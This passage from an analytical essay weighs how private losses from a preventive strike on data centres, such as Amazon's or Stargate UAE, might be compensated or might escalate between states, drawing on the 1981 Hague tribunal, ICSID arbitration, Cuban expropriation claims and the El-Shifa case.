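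A peace deal may be Amazon's best chance of compensation, because Iran has paid American companies under an earlier deal. In 1981 Iran released its American hostages, and the United States released Iranian money it had frozen. The two governments created a tribunal in The Hague for claims arising from the revolution and set aside $1 billion of the money to pay American claimants. The tribunal eventually awarded them more than $2 billion. In return, the United States ended the claimants' lawsuits in American courts. A new deal could copy this arrangement, but the two governments could also cancel each other's claims and leave Amazon with nothing.

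### Whether large private losses would change the reaction

Governments created investment arbitration partly to keep companies' disputes from becoming conflicts between states. In 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports to force it to pay debts owed to their citizens. Today an investor with such a claim can usually go to arbitration. Under the ICSID convention, its home state may not also pursue the claim unless the losing state refuses to comply with the award.

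Private losses might calm a dispute by turning it into a long argument over money. That works when the host state caused the loss, because the owner can take the host to arbitration. After a preventive strike, the owner has no comparable way to pursue the attacker, so it would have to ask its home government for help.

The home government might then keep up the pressure for decades. After Cuba nationalized American property in the early 1960s, a US commission certified 5,913 claims worth about $1.9 billion. Cuba has not settled them, and US law requires progress on them, among other conditions, before the embargo can be fully lifted. The Cold War and domestic politics also kept the embargo in place, but the claims gave its supporters another reason to defend it.

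Companies do not always want to confront the state that attacked them. Amazon's shares rose about 3 percent after the March strikes, and Abuwasel reports that analysts expected customers to start paying for backup capacity in more than one region. A company with factories or customers in the striking state would have even more reason to stay quiet, because that state could seize its property. The owner of the El-Shifa factory, who had no such worries, spent years suing the United States but lost.

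The size of the loss probably matters most. A large cloud company can absorb the cost of a few damaged buildings, but if a strike destroyed the $30 billion first phase of Stargate UAE, banks in several countries might have to report losses within weeks. Their governments would face demands to impose sanctions and seize the striking state's assets within their reach, long before a tribunal could hear a claim.
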